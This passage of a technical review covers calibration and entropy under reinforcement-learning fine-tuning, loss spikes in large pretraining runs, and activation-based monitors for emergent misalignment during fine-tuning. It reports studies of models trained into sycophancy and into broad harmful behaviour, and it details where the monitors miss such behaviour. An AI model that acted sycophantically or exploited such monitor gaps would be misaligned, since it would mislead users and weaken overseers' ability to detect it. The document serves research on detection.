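| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 0.98 | 45.0% |
| GRPO, entropy held near its starting level | 0.309 | 0.73 | 45.4% |

Accuracy rose from 20.4% before training to almost the same level in all three runs, although entropy differed by a factor of 17. Training on less varied problems also tended to lower entropy.

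They traced the fall in entropy to positive advantages. A model mostly samples tokens that already have a high probability, so rewarding its right answers mostly raises those probabilities further. Penalties for wrong answers have the opposite effect. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on samples with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.884 when they trained only on samples with advantages of zero or less.

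Average entropy is still an ambiguous signal. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, trained models of two sizes with six RLVR methods and found that entropy didn't predict which model would be most accurate. One method drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, but its models solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test.

One reason is that the average mixes right and wrong answers. Wrong solutions had higher entropy than right ones in all 12 comparisons, though in two of them the difference could be due to chance once the researchers compared solutions to the same questions. Suppose entropy is 0.2 on right answers and 0.4 on wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and those two values stay the same, average entropy falls from 0.32 to 0.26 because the model has learned to answer more questions correctly, not because it has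 become overconfident.

Entropy measured only on wrong answers would be a better signal. Tracking it adds almost no computation during RLVR, because the automatic check has already graded every sample. If it falls, the model is becoming more certain of its mistakes. Neither paper tested whether this happens before calibration gets worse on held-out questions, so we don't know how early a warning it would give.

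Some failures also have more direct signs than entropy. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. The model's solutions had begun to hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Counting finished answers would detect that problem.

### Calibration and ranking after reinforcement learning

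Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning makes confidence less useful, partly because they test different things. *Know When You're Wrong*, which trained Qwen3-4B on identical data with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, ran each method for 1,600 steps. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the probabilities of the options. For free-text answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes". The results are averages over seven tasks:

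| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning repaired most of the miscalibration. GRPO lowered ECE slightly, which the paper attributes to higher accuracy, and left ranking unchanged.

On TriviaQA, fine-tuning moved most answers into the middle of the confidence range. Before it, 25% of answers had a confidence below 0.1 and 31% below 0.9, so only 6% fell in between. Afterwards, these shares were 1.6% and 83.5%, so about 82% fell in between. Changing a confidence threshold within this range now affects many more answers, for example when a system uses it to decide which questions to look up.

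However, the training data included the same seven tasks and the same "Is this answer correct?" question that the researchers used to measure confidence. The result shows that cross-entropy training on labelled answers can restore calibration after reinforcement learning, but it does not show that every kind of fine-tuning will do so or that the improvement carries over to new tasks.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning gives the best confidence for choosing among finished solutions. They sampled many solutions to each maths problem and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the 10% most confident solutions. Restricting the vote in this way raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% for the model trained with GRPO, but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. More than 80% of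 the GRPO model's gain came from two AIME sets with 30 problems each, but its accuracy also rose from 83.2% to 86.7% on the 500 problems of MATH500.

The two findings are compatible, because choosing between solutions requires only good ranking, which an overconfident model can still have.

Results on ranking conflict. Ma and colleagues found that average AUROC on their five maths sets fell from 0.776 to 0.749 during GRPO, and Jin and colleagues also found that right and wrong solutions became harder to tell apart. But both pooled solutions to different questions, whereas Li and colleagues compared solutions to the same question. These comparisons can give different results because a model's confidence can identify its best attempt at a problem without showing which problems are too hard for it.

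Li and colleagues' other results support this explanation. They measured the model's confidence before it had written any reasoning and used it to predict which problems the model would solve. The AUROC was 0.320 after GRPO, compared with 0.594 for the starting model. A value below 0.5 means the model tended to be more confident about the problems it went on to fail. Confidence became informative only after the model had committed to an approach, and using just the last 40% of each solution made the filtered vote slightly more accurate. An experiment that measured both kinds of ranking in the same checkpoints would settle whether the explanation is right.

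### Rewards for agreeing with the user

A reward can also favour wrong answers directly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether teaching a model sycophancy, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, damages its calibration on ordinary questions. The study used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on prompts with a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with that answer, lost 1 for contradicting it, and could earn up to half a point more for sounding certain.

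After 750 steps, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so the experiment doesn't show the collapse described in the paper's title. It also doesn't rule out a modest effect, since the 95% interval for the trained model ran from 0.082 to 0.135. Before training, the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo thinks this resistance weakened the effect. Longer training might give a clearer result.

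### Rewards for calibrated confidence

The most direct remedy is to include calibration in the reward. In the method from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model states a confidence $q$ after its answer and earns

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest at $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. Honest confidence therefore pays, and so does choosing the answer that is most likely to be right. For a model torn between two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the best strategy is still to give the first one every time, but to state a confidence of 60%.

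With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, the model could gain by being wrong on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn at most −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong would earn 0 if the model stated zero confidence.

On HotpotQA, this reward gave an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, and accuracy was 62.1% instead of 63.0%. On maths, ECE was 0.10 instead of 0.26, with nearly the same accuracy. The HotpotQA model was still overconfident on the other question sets, with an ECE of 0.21. Its answers were also longer, at 249 tokens instead of 92, because they included a discussion of uncertainty before the confidence score. Without that discussion, answers were 113 tokens long and ECE on HotpotQA rose to 0.09.

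Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they tried the same reward on Qwen3-8B. The model scored 32.8% on AIME24, compared with 40.0% for GRPO with a stated confidence. Their method, DCPO, therefore trains correctness and calibration separately. The solution tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based only on how close the stated number is to a target. The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the correctness of the individual answer (1 or 0). If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for the right ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

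DCPO's average ECE was 0.128, and its accuracy was 60.8%, about the same as GRPO's 60.4%. The paper compares this ECE with 0.435, the ECE of stated confidence before any training. GRPO's ECE was 0.372 for stated confidence and 0.248 for token probabilities, so DCPO's improvement over GRPO is smaller than that comparison suggests, but still large. When the researchers merged the two goals again, ECE doubled to 0.258 and accuracy fell to 57.3%.

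DCPO's reward has a flaw that would be easy to fix. It penalizes the absolute distance between the model's stated confidence and the target, so the best single guess is the median target. If a model can't tell its six right answers from its two wrong ones, it earns the most reward by stating 0.875 for all eight, although only 75% are right. Penalizing the squared distance would make 0.75 the best choice.

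Both methods correct the model's stated confidence. DCPO still trains the solution with the ordinary reward, so the token probabilities probably keep rising as they do in GRPO. A developer using such a method would have to track stated confidence and token probabilities separately.

Stated confidence can become better calibrated on average without getting much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, followed Qwen3-8B through training with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. ECE fell, but AUROC didn't rise. The model had only shifted between a few high confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

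The cause is how the model states its confidence before reinforcement learning. In the three models Wang and colleagues examined, fewer than 5% of answers came with a stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang and colleagues proved that the training signal for each level is proportional to how often the model states it, so if a model states 95% in 99 of 100 cases, the other levels get almost no signal.

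Their solution is to add supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, using examples spread evenly across the whole range of confidence. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five calibration rewards they tested, while accuracy stayed similar. The main drawback is preparing the examples, which requires the model to answer each training question 50 times to measure how often it is right.

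## Logs of large training runs: loss spikes and what precedes them

Developers save checkpoints of a large model only occasionally, but the training software logs the loss at every step. Normally the loss fluctuates a little around a slowly falling level. Sometimes it jumps far above that level within a few steps, which developers call a loss spike. Most spikes fade quickly, but some end in divergence, where the loss stays high and the run fails. If spikes happened when a model becomes overconfident, or shortly before, developers could use the loss they already log as a warning.

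### How to detect a spike

Whether a jump counts as a spike depends on how much the loss usually fluctuates. The K2 Team measured this in *K2-V2* (2025), its report on an earlier 70-billion-parameter model, and again in *K2-Horizon*. For the loss $y_t$ at step $t$, the team takes the median $m_t$ over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run. The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance between the loss and this running median. The score is then

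$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

For normally distributed noise, 1.4826 times the MAD equals the standard deviation. Medians work better here than averages because a few extreme steps hardly change them. With a median of 0.89, a MAD of 0.008 and a loss of 1.07, the score is

$$z = \frac{1.07 - 0.89}{1.4826 \times 0.008} \approx 15$$

A step counts as a spike if its score is above 5, which in this example means a loss above 0.95. Normal noise would almost never reach that level in 200,000 steps. In *K2-Horizon*, a spike episode lasts until the score has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row.

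The team calculated these scores after training. During the flagship run, the team used a simpler monitor with fixed loss thresholds. The monitor restarted training from a checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and went above 1.2 at least once. A single-step spike to 1.07 wouldn't trigger it.

The fixed values work only while the loss stays in the same range. When the team changed the flagship's data mixture, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 and later settled near 0.98. At that level, the loss on ordinary steps is usually above 0.97, so the values need adjusting.

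### Spikes in the K2-Horizon runs

The K2 Team counted spikes in the pretraining of all six K2-Horizon models. When the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, it discarded the later steps, so the table counts spikes on those discarded branches separately. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps, the usual distance between checkpoints. The largest model trained in two phases on different data mixtures.

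| Model | Steps | Spikes leading to the final model | Spikes on discarded branches | Share of all spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
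| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

If spikes were equally likely at every step, 40% of them would fall in the first 40% of a run. In the runs with a constant peak learning rate, the share was between 43% and 67%, so spikes continued until late in training. In the 0.9B run, where the learning rate fell steadily, the share was 91%. K2-V2's learning rate also fell during training, and the vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40%.

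The K2 Team suspects that the constant learning rate explains the late spikes. This is plausible, but the runs also differ in model size and data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

The training data alone can't explain the spikes. The 7B and 32B models were trained on the same batches at every step, but the 7B model had 509 spikes and the 32B model had 105. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches and peak learning rate, but had 226 and 33 spikes respectively. Their different architectures could account for that difference.

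Most spikes in the largest model were short. Half of those in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, though the median peak score was about 17 and the highest about 950. One much longer spike began at step 84,114, when the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team restarted training from step 82,001, and the new run passed the same point without a spike.

Other spikes kept coming back after restarts. Around step 199,555, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18, so training restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Going back to step 196,000 solved this, but new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. Training restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

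Both the weights and the data seem to matter in such cases. The same checkpoint failed repeatedly at the same place, while slightly different weights passed it. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found that skipping the batch that triggers a spike only postponed the next one in small language models.

Every replay that spikes after a restart counts as another episode, so many of the 184 spikes on discarded branches may be repeats of a few events. Because the events that recurred after the most restarts came near the end of phase 1, the repeats also lower the share of spikes in the first 40% of that phase.

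The damage from spikes depends on how long they last. *K2-V2* reports that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tests, so the team rolled back after those and let training continue through narrow ones. The deepest rollback in the 375B run discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

### The gradient norm as a warning

A large gradient means the loss is changing steeply, so the overall size of the gradient (the gradient norm) seems a natural warning sign of a spike. The K2 Team tested this on the 375B model, adjusting for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

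The odds of a loss spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2 for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the gradient norm over the preceding ten steps. Elevated values 11 to 100 steps before a spike made no measurable difference.

A high gradient norm is a weak signal of a coming loss spike because spikes are rare. Phase 1 had 267 spikes in 210,000 steps, or about one in 790 steps. When the gradient norm is two standard deviations above normal, the odds that a spike starts at the next step are $1.9^2 \approx 3.6$ times as high, but the chance is still only about 1 in 220.

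As a rough estimate, an alarm at that level would go off on about 2.3% of steps, or nearly 4,800 in phase 1, if the logarithm of the gradient norm is normally distributed. It would catch about 23 of the 267 spikes, or one for about every 200 flagged steps. The ratio would be worse in phase 2, which had one spike in about 2,200 steps, and in the 36B model, which had one in about 33,000.

Ten steps also leaves very little time to act. The K2 Team's loss monitor ran only every 30 minutes, so a warning from the gradient norm would need a separate automatic response. The team doesn't treat the rise in gradient norm as an independent warning, since it may already be part of the spike.

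### When certainty itself causes a spike

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes a spike as a training step that overshoots in a steep valley of the loss, but calls the cause of spikes in large pretraining runs an open question. In small networks trained for a long time on the same examples, researchers have found one definite cause, which starts with the network becoming extremely confident.

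The gradient on the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label, and its values add up to zero across the options. But computers store numbers with limited precision, so if the correct option's probability is close enough to 1, it rounds to exactly 1. The gradient for that option is then zero while the others stay slightly positive, so the values no longer add up to zero.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, calculated where this happens. They define the margin as the correct option's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all other logits, so that confidence is $\sigma(m)$:

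| Number format | Margin at which the gradient vanishes | Probability of the correct option |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (bf16) | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| 32-bit (fp32) | 16.6 | 0.99999994 |

The spike itself comes from the optimizer. Adam, which AdamW is based on, divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. While nearly all gradients are zero, this average shrinks. When the margin of a few examples falls back below the limit, their gradients return. Adam divides them by the now tiny average and takes a huge step.

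Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, measured updates about 50 times larger than in the previous epoch, and the loss returned to the level of random guessing. These loss spikes disappeared when they calculated only the loss in 64-bit precision, which is strong evidence that rounding causes them.

Barron and colleagues removed the spikes by rewriting the loss formula so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. In one experiment, a network learned to compute the remainder when $a^2 + b^2$ is divided by 97. A spike cut its test accuracy from 61% to 23% with the standard loss, whereas accuracy kept rising to 85% with the corrected loss.

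Spikes of this kind can also help. In another arithmetic task, Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy jump after each spike. According to Barron and colleagues, in networks that normalize their features and have no weight decay, the spikes can act like an accidental cut in the learning rate.

These experiments also show a limit on how far logits grow after a network has fitted its training data. Barron and colleagues found that, with weight decay, the margin levels off at about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that Adam adds to its denominator. At the usual value of $10^{-8}$, this limit is about 18.4. The model's confidence at that margin is 0.99999999, so the limit does not prevent overconfidence on held-out data.

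This mechanism probably doesn't explain many spikes in pretraining. It requires the model to be almost certain of nearly every example in a batch, but new text always contains words the model can't predict. Liu and colleagues note that in more practical tasks, rounding can make the weights grow quickly without causing visible spikes.

### Large logits without high confidence

Rounding can also cause failures in language models that aren't certain of their answers. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so the average logit could in principle drift to any value without affecting the model. In practice, when the logits are large, rounding leaves fewer digits for the differences between them.

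*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The option with the larger logit has a probability of 0.142. If rounding turns 128.5 into 128, that probability falls to 0.091, the same as the others. If all the logits were 128 lower, a computer could store the 0.5 difference exactly.

To study what happens when this drift continues for a long time, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, far more than is usual for that size. Some runs looked healthy for most of training, but then the loss rose and never recovered. The researchers call these failures time-bomb spikes.

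The precision of the last layer, which produces the logits, determined whether and when the runs failed. Runs that used 16-bit numbers throughout this layer failed first. Those that kept a 32-bit copy of the weights but calculated in 16 bits failed later, and runs that did everything in 32 bits stayed stable in all five repetitions.

Before each failure, the rounding error in the logits grew by orders of magnitude. A developer could track this error by occasionally recalculating the logits in 32 bits and comparing them with the originals. It is a more promising warning than the gradient norm, but Chen and colleagues didn't test how many false alarms it would give. They used a peak learning rate of 0.1 in these runs, more than 100 times the highest rate in K2-Horizon's pretraining, and they caution that the results may not transfer fully to larger models.

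These failures differ from the spikes that follow extreme confidence. When Chen and colleagues tried Barron and colleagues' corrected loss in the runs that used 16-bit numbers throughout, it delayed the failures but didn't prevent them.

### The z-loss penalty

A common remedy for drifting logits is z-loss, which adds a penalty on the softmax denominator to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,(\ln Z)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

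The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.0001. The penalty is zero when $Z = 1$, which any set of probabilities can satisfy if each logit equals the logarithm of its probability. An example with two options shows how little the penalty depends on confidence:

| Logits | Confidence | $\ln Z$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.69 and −0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.01 and −4.61 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and 100 | 0.50 | 100.7 | 1.01 |

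The penalty is high in the last row because the logits are large, although the model is completely undecided, and zero in the second row, where the model is almost certain. Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that z-loss also doesn't stop a single logit from becoming extremely negative. If this happens to the logits of all the wrong options, confidence approaches 1 without any penalty.

Two other remedies have the same limitation. One subtracts the average output embedding after each step, which keeps the average logit at zero but leaves all probabilities unchanged. The other, soft-capping, limits every logit to a range such as −30 to 30. Two logits can still differ by almost 60, far more than is needed to give one token a probability close to 1.

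In experiments by Stollenwerk and colleagues with models of up to 221 million parameters, both methods kept training more stable than z-loss did. That may be a good reason to use them, but a stable logit scale doesn't indicate whether the model is calibrated.

### Attention logits and noisy data

Language models also use logits inside their attention layers, where they determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. When these attention logits become very large, almost all the weight goes to a single token and training can become unstable. This is a kind of certainty about which token to use, which is different from certainty about which answer is right.

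Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, used attention logits to separate two causes of failed runs. They inserted random tokens into clean text and trained each configuration with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

No run diverged with clean data and the same settings. No runs of a 540-million-parameter model diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, but all did at 70%. Noise drawn from only five tokens did more harm than noise drawn from the whole vocabulary. Deeper models were more sensitive, and a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise.

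The researchers then compared these runs with others that had clean data but too high a learning rate. At step 1,000, they recorded the largest attention logit:

- With noisy data, configurations became unstable above about 1,800.
- With a high learning rate, they became unstable above about 4,000.

Even when every noisy run diverged, the largest attention logits stayed below 4,000. If a run's largest logit is between the two thresholds before it diverges, noisy data is therefore the more likely cause. The same thresholds worked for models of several sizes.

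The thresholds apply to configurations, not to single runs. Above the threshold, at least one of the 20 runs diverged, but others could remain stable. Developers who train a large model only once can therefore learn that their settings are risky, but not whether their run will fail.

The earliest divergence also happened at step 1,000, so the reading gave no advance warning of it, though it could warn of later failures in the 20,000-step runs. The numbers depend on the setup. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier study found a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000 for high learning rates. All divergences disappeared when they used QK-layernorm, which normalizes the vectors from which the model calculates its attention logits. Models that already use it would need a different warning sign.

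### Do spikes have anything to do with overconfidence?

None of these studies measured calibration before, during or after a spike. The only direct evidence of a connection between confidence and spikes comes from small networks trained repeatedly on the same data, where near-certainty about correct training answers leads to spikes. A spike in those networks would therefore be a late sign of that confidence.

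Loss spikes became rarer as training went on in K2-V2. In the K2-Horizon runs with a constant learning rate, they were spread fairly evenly or came somewhat more often early on. This timing doesn't suggest that growing confidence causes spikes, because if it did, they should become more common over the course of training.

A spike could still make a model overconfident for a short time. In the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, good calibration depends on the model being near a minimum of the loss. A model that has just taken a bad step is no longer near one, so poor calibration would be unsurprising.

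The loss alone usually can't show whether a model became overconfident during a spike. When the loss rises from 0.89 to 1.07, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens falls from 0.41 to 0.34. This could happen because the model became less certain in general or because it became confident in wrong tokens.

The largest spikes are an exception. K2-Horizon's 375B model has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of $\ln 250{,}624 \approx 12.4$. Near step 199,555, the loss reached about 18, which is much worse than uniform guessing. A loss that high is possible only if the model gave many of the correct tokens almost no probability, so it must have been badly miscalibrated on that text. The K2 Team discarded this branch, so the spike is not part of the final model's training history.

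For smaller spikes, developers could log the entropy of the model's predictions alongside the loss. If the probabilities of all tokens are calibrated, the average loss equals the average entropy. When both rise, the model is becoming less certain, but when only the loss rises, it is becoming overconfident. On text that is new to the model, this comparison requires no extra test questions.

Outsiders can't easily check what happens during a spike. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, so a four-step spike has less than a 2% chance of including one, and the released checkpoints are much farther apart.

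### Benchmark scores can fall without a spike

A model's behaviour can be unstable even when its loss looks normal. At 20,000 steps into the first stage of midtraining, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model scored about 28 percentage points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, than at the previous test. Its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell by about 15 points. The loss did not spike at the same time. By the next tested checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop.

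The 375B model had similar temporary drops on a reasoning benchmark and a coding benchmark during its last stage of midtraining, which had no loss spikes. These cases resemble the sudden swings that Wen and colleagues found in Olmo 3, but the drops here were on ordinary benchmarks. Training loss averages over all kinds of text, so it can barely change even when the model gets much worse at answering one kind of question.

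*K2-Horizon* doesn't explain the drops. The model may have temporarily lost the ability to solve the problems, or it may only have changed how it wrote its answers, so that the automatic scoring no longer recognized them. The report also doesn't give the model's confidence. When accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 28 points, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 28 points if confidence stayed the same, but didn't change if confidence fell just as much. If the affected checkpoint is among the 68 that the team released for this model, anyone could check whether confidence fell by comparing the checkpoint's option probabilities with those of its neighbours.

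## Tests of early warning: monitors scored against known outcomes

To find out whether an alarm works, researchers need training runs in which they know when the trouble started. They can then count how often the alarm went off, how often it should have, and how many steps passed between the alarm and the trouble. Such tests can support three different claims:

- **Detection:** the alarm goes off once the change has happened, ideally at a lower cost than testing for the change directly.
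- **Early warning:** the alarm goes off before the change, with enough time to act.
- **Forecasting:** a prediction made long before the change, perhaps before the run starts, gives its approximate date.

Early warning differs from detection in its lead time, which is the number of training steps from the alarm until the behaviour crosses a threshold. Lead time is negative if the alarm comes late. For example, a rising gradient norm gives at most about ten steps' notice of a loss spike, and loss curvature gave no lead over calibration error in small image classifiers.

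The best tests of early-warning monitors concern emergent misalignment, reward hacking and training collapse, so they are only partly relevant to overconfidence. They show which kinds of measurement change early and how many alarms are false, but a monitor that detects harmful models may be useless for detecting overconfident ones.

### Seven directions inside the model

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. A model that learns to write insecure code, for example, may start to recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor for it from the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt. It works in four steps:

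1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers give the model five instructions that describe a trait, such as harmlessness, and five that describe its opposite, each combined with the same 30 questions. The difference between the average activations in the two groups, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction $d$.
2. They do this for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
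3. Every 10 training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations. If $\bar h_k$ is the average at step $k$ and $\bar h_0$ the average before training, the drift along a direction is

$$\Delta s = \frac{(\bar h_k - \bar h_0)\cdot d}{\lVert \bar h_0\rVert}$$

4. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, converts the seven drifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The alarm goes off if the prediction is above 6%.

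Nghiem and colleagues measured the true rate at each checkpoint by having the model answer 72 open questions and GPT-4o grade the answers. They fitted the random forests on 48 fine-tuning runs with four datasets, then tested them on 36 runs with three other datasets. Each run used one of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The test runs had 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of these and gave false alarms at 5 of the 251 safe checkpoints. Other signals did worse:

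| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for "evil" behaviour | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

### When the alarm went off

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. The alarm came before the run became dangerous in 4 of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and late in 4. The median lead time was 0 steps and the mean was 0.4. This is strong evidence that the monitor detects dangerous runs, but not that it gives early warning. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a screening test that takes little compute.

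The error counts for each model and dataset show that all four early alarms came in runs on risky financial advice, three with LLaMA (10 steps early) and one with Qwen (20 steps early). Those four runs also produced all five false alarms, so the flags scored as errors at individual checkpoints are the same ones counted as early warnings in the timing analysis. The four misses came from the four late alarms, each one checkpoint late. The monitor therefore went off within 20 steps of every crossing, and it never went off in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

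A lead of 10 steps is hard to distinguish from noise, because the step at which the crossing occurs is uncertain. With 72 usable answers, a checkpoint counts as dangerous at five misaligned answers but not at four. At a true rate of 6%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so chance alone could move the crossing by a checkpoint or more. The three LLaMA runs agree, which makes their lead more credible, but they cover only one model and one dataset.

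### When dangerous checkpoints are rare

In this test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. Most developers would expect a much lower share, and that changes how far they can trust an alarm. If a share $\pi$ of checkpoints is dangerous, the monitor catches a share $h$ of those, and it gives false alarms at a share $f$ of the safe ones, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h + (1-\pi) f}$$

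With the measured values $h = 0.982$ and $f = 0.020$, this gives:

| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, 10,000 checkpoints include 100 dangerous ones, and the monitor catches 98 of them. It also flags about 197 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about one alarm in three is correct. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because it is based on only five false alarms, and the paper's 95% interval for it runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. At the low end, 71% of alarms would be correct, and at the high end, 18% would be.

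Such a monitor could still save a lot of testing. If each alarm only leads to a proper test of the model's behaviour, a developer would test about 3% of the checkpoints and catch nearly all the dangerous ones.

However, the rate of false alarms depends on which harmless runs are used. All 12 safe runs used the same dataset of number sequences, which hardly moved the models along the seven directions. Nghiem and colleagues ran a harder test, fine-tuning each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same questions. In LLaMA, the harmless training caused 72% as much drift as the dangerous training. The monitor still gave false alarms at only 0.9% of safe checkpoints, but it missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

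### Changes that break the monitor

The random forest needs training examples from runs that went wrong, and these have to cover enough of the ways a run can go wrong. After Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from the fitting data, the forest missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in runs on such advice, and it missed 68% when they also removed the extreme-sports data.

The alarm threshold transfers less well than the directions do. Rewording the instructions that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8% to 8.8%. The monitor was fitted on LoRA runs, and it missed about 22% when tested on full fine-tuning runs. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a random forest fitted on the smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, and refitting it on the larger model's own runs reduced the misses to 9. Refitting didn't solve the problem for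 models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

Including confidence among the seven directions doesn't make the monitor a test for overconfidence. The confidence direction comes from instructions about how to behave, so it may reflect an assertive tone rather than a gap between confidence and accuracy. It also added little to detection. The monitor missed 4 checkpoints with all seven directions and 7 without confidence, but it again missed only 4 when the researchers removed both confidence and sycophancy. With the honesty direction alone, it missed 6.

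The main pattern of drift in the fitting runs includes higher confidence and lower harmlessness. But training LLaMA and Gemma on ordinary maths problems moved them in nearly the same direction, though less far. Fitting the same seven drifts to positive calibration error instead of misalignment would show whether they contain any information about calibration.

### The last safe checkpoint

If misalignment appears only after a model has learned its task, a developer could avoid it by stopping training between those two points. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for such a gap. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, with two random seeds each, and trained matching control models on secure code. At each saved checkpoint, the model and its control completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, and another model graded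 the completions for alignment.

A checkpoint counted as safe if the model trained on insecure code didn't score significantly worse than its control. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three other models did so with one. The last safe checkpoints were:

| Last safe step | Share of the task learned by then | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.3% | DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed |
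| 8 | 100% | DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed |
| 12 | 75.1% | Qwen3-235B, second seed |
| 24 | 96.6% | Qwen3-235B, first seed |
| 28 | 87.2% | Llama-3.1-70B |
| 32 | 100% | Qwen3-30B-Base |
| 36 | 98.5% | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and changing the seed moved it from 24 to 12 in Qwen3-235B. A fixed stopping point early enough for all seven runs would have cut off much of the training in some of them.

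Schreiber and Goldstein found these steps in hindsight, by comparing each run with a control that most developers wouldn't have. A larger set of prompts could also reveal a significant difference at an earlier checkpoint.

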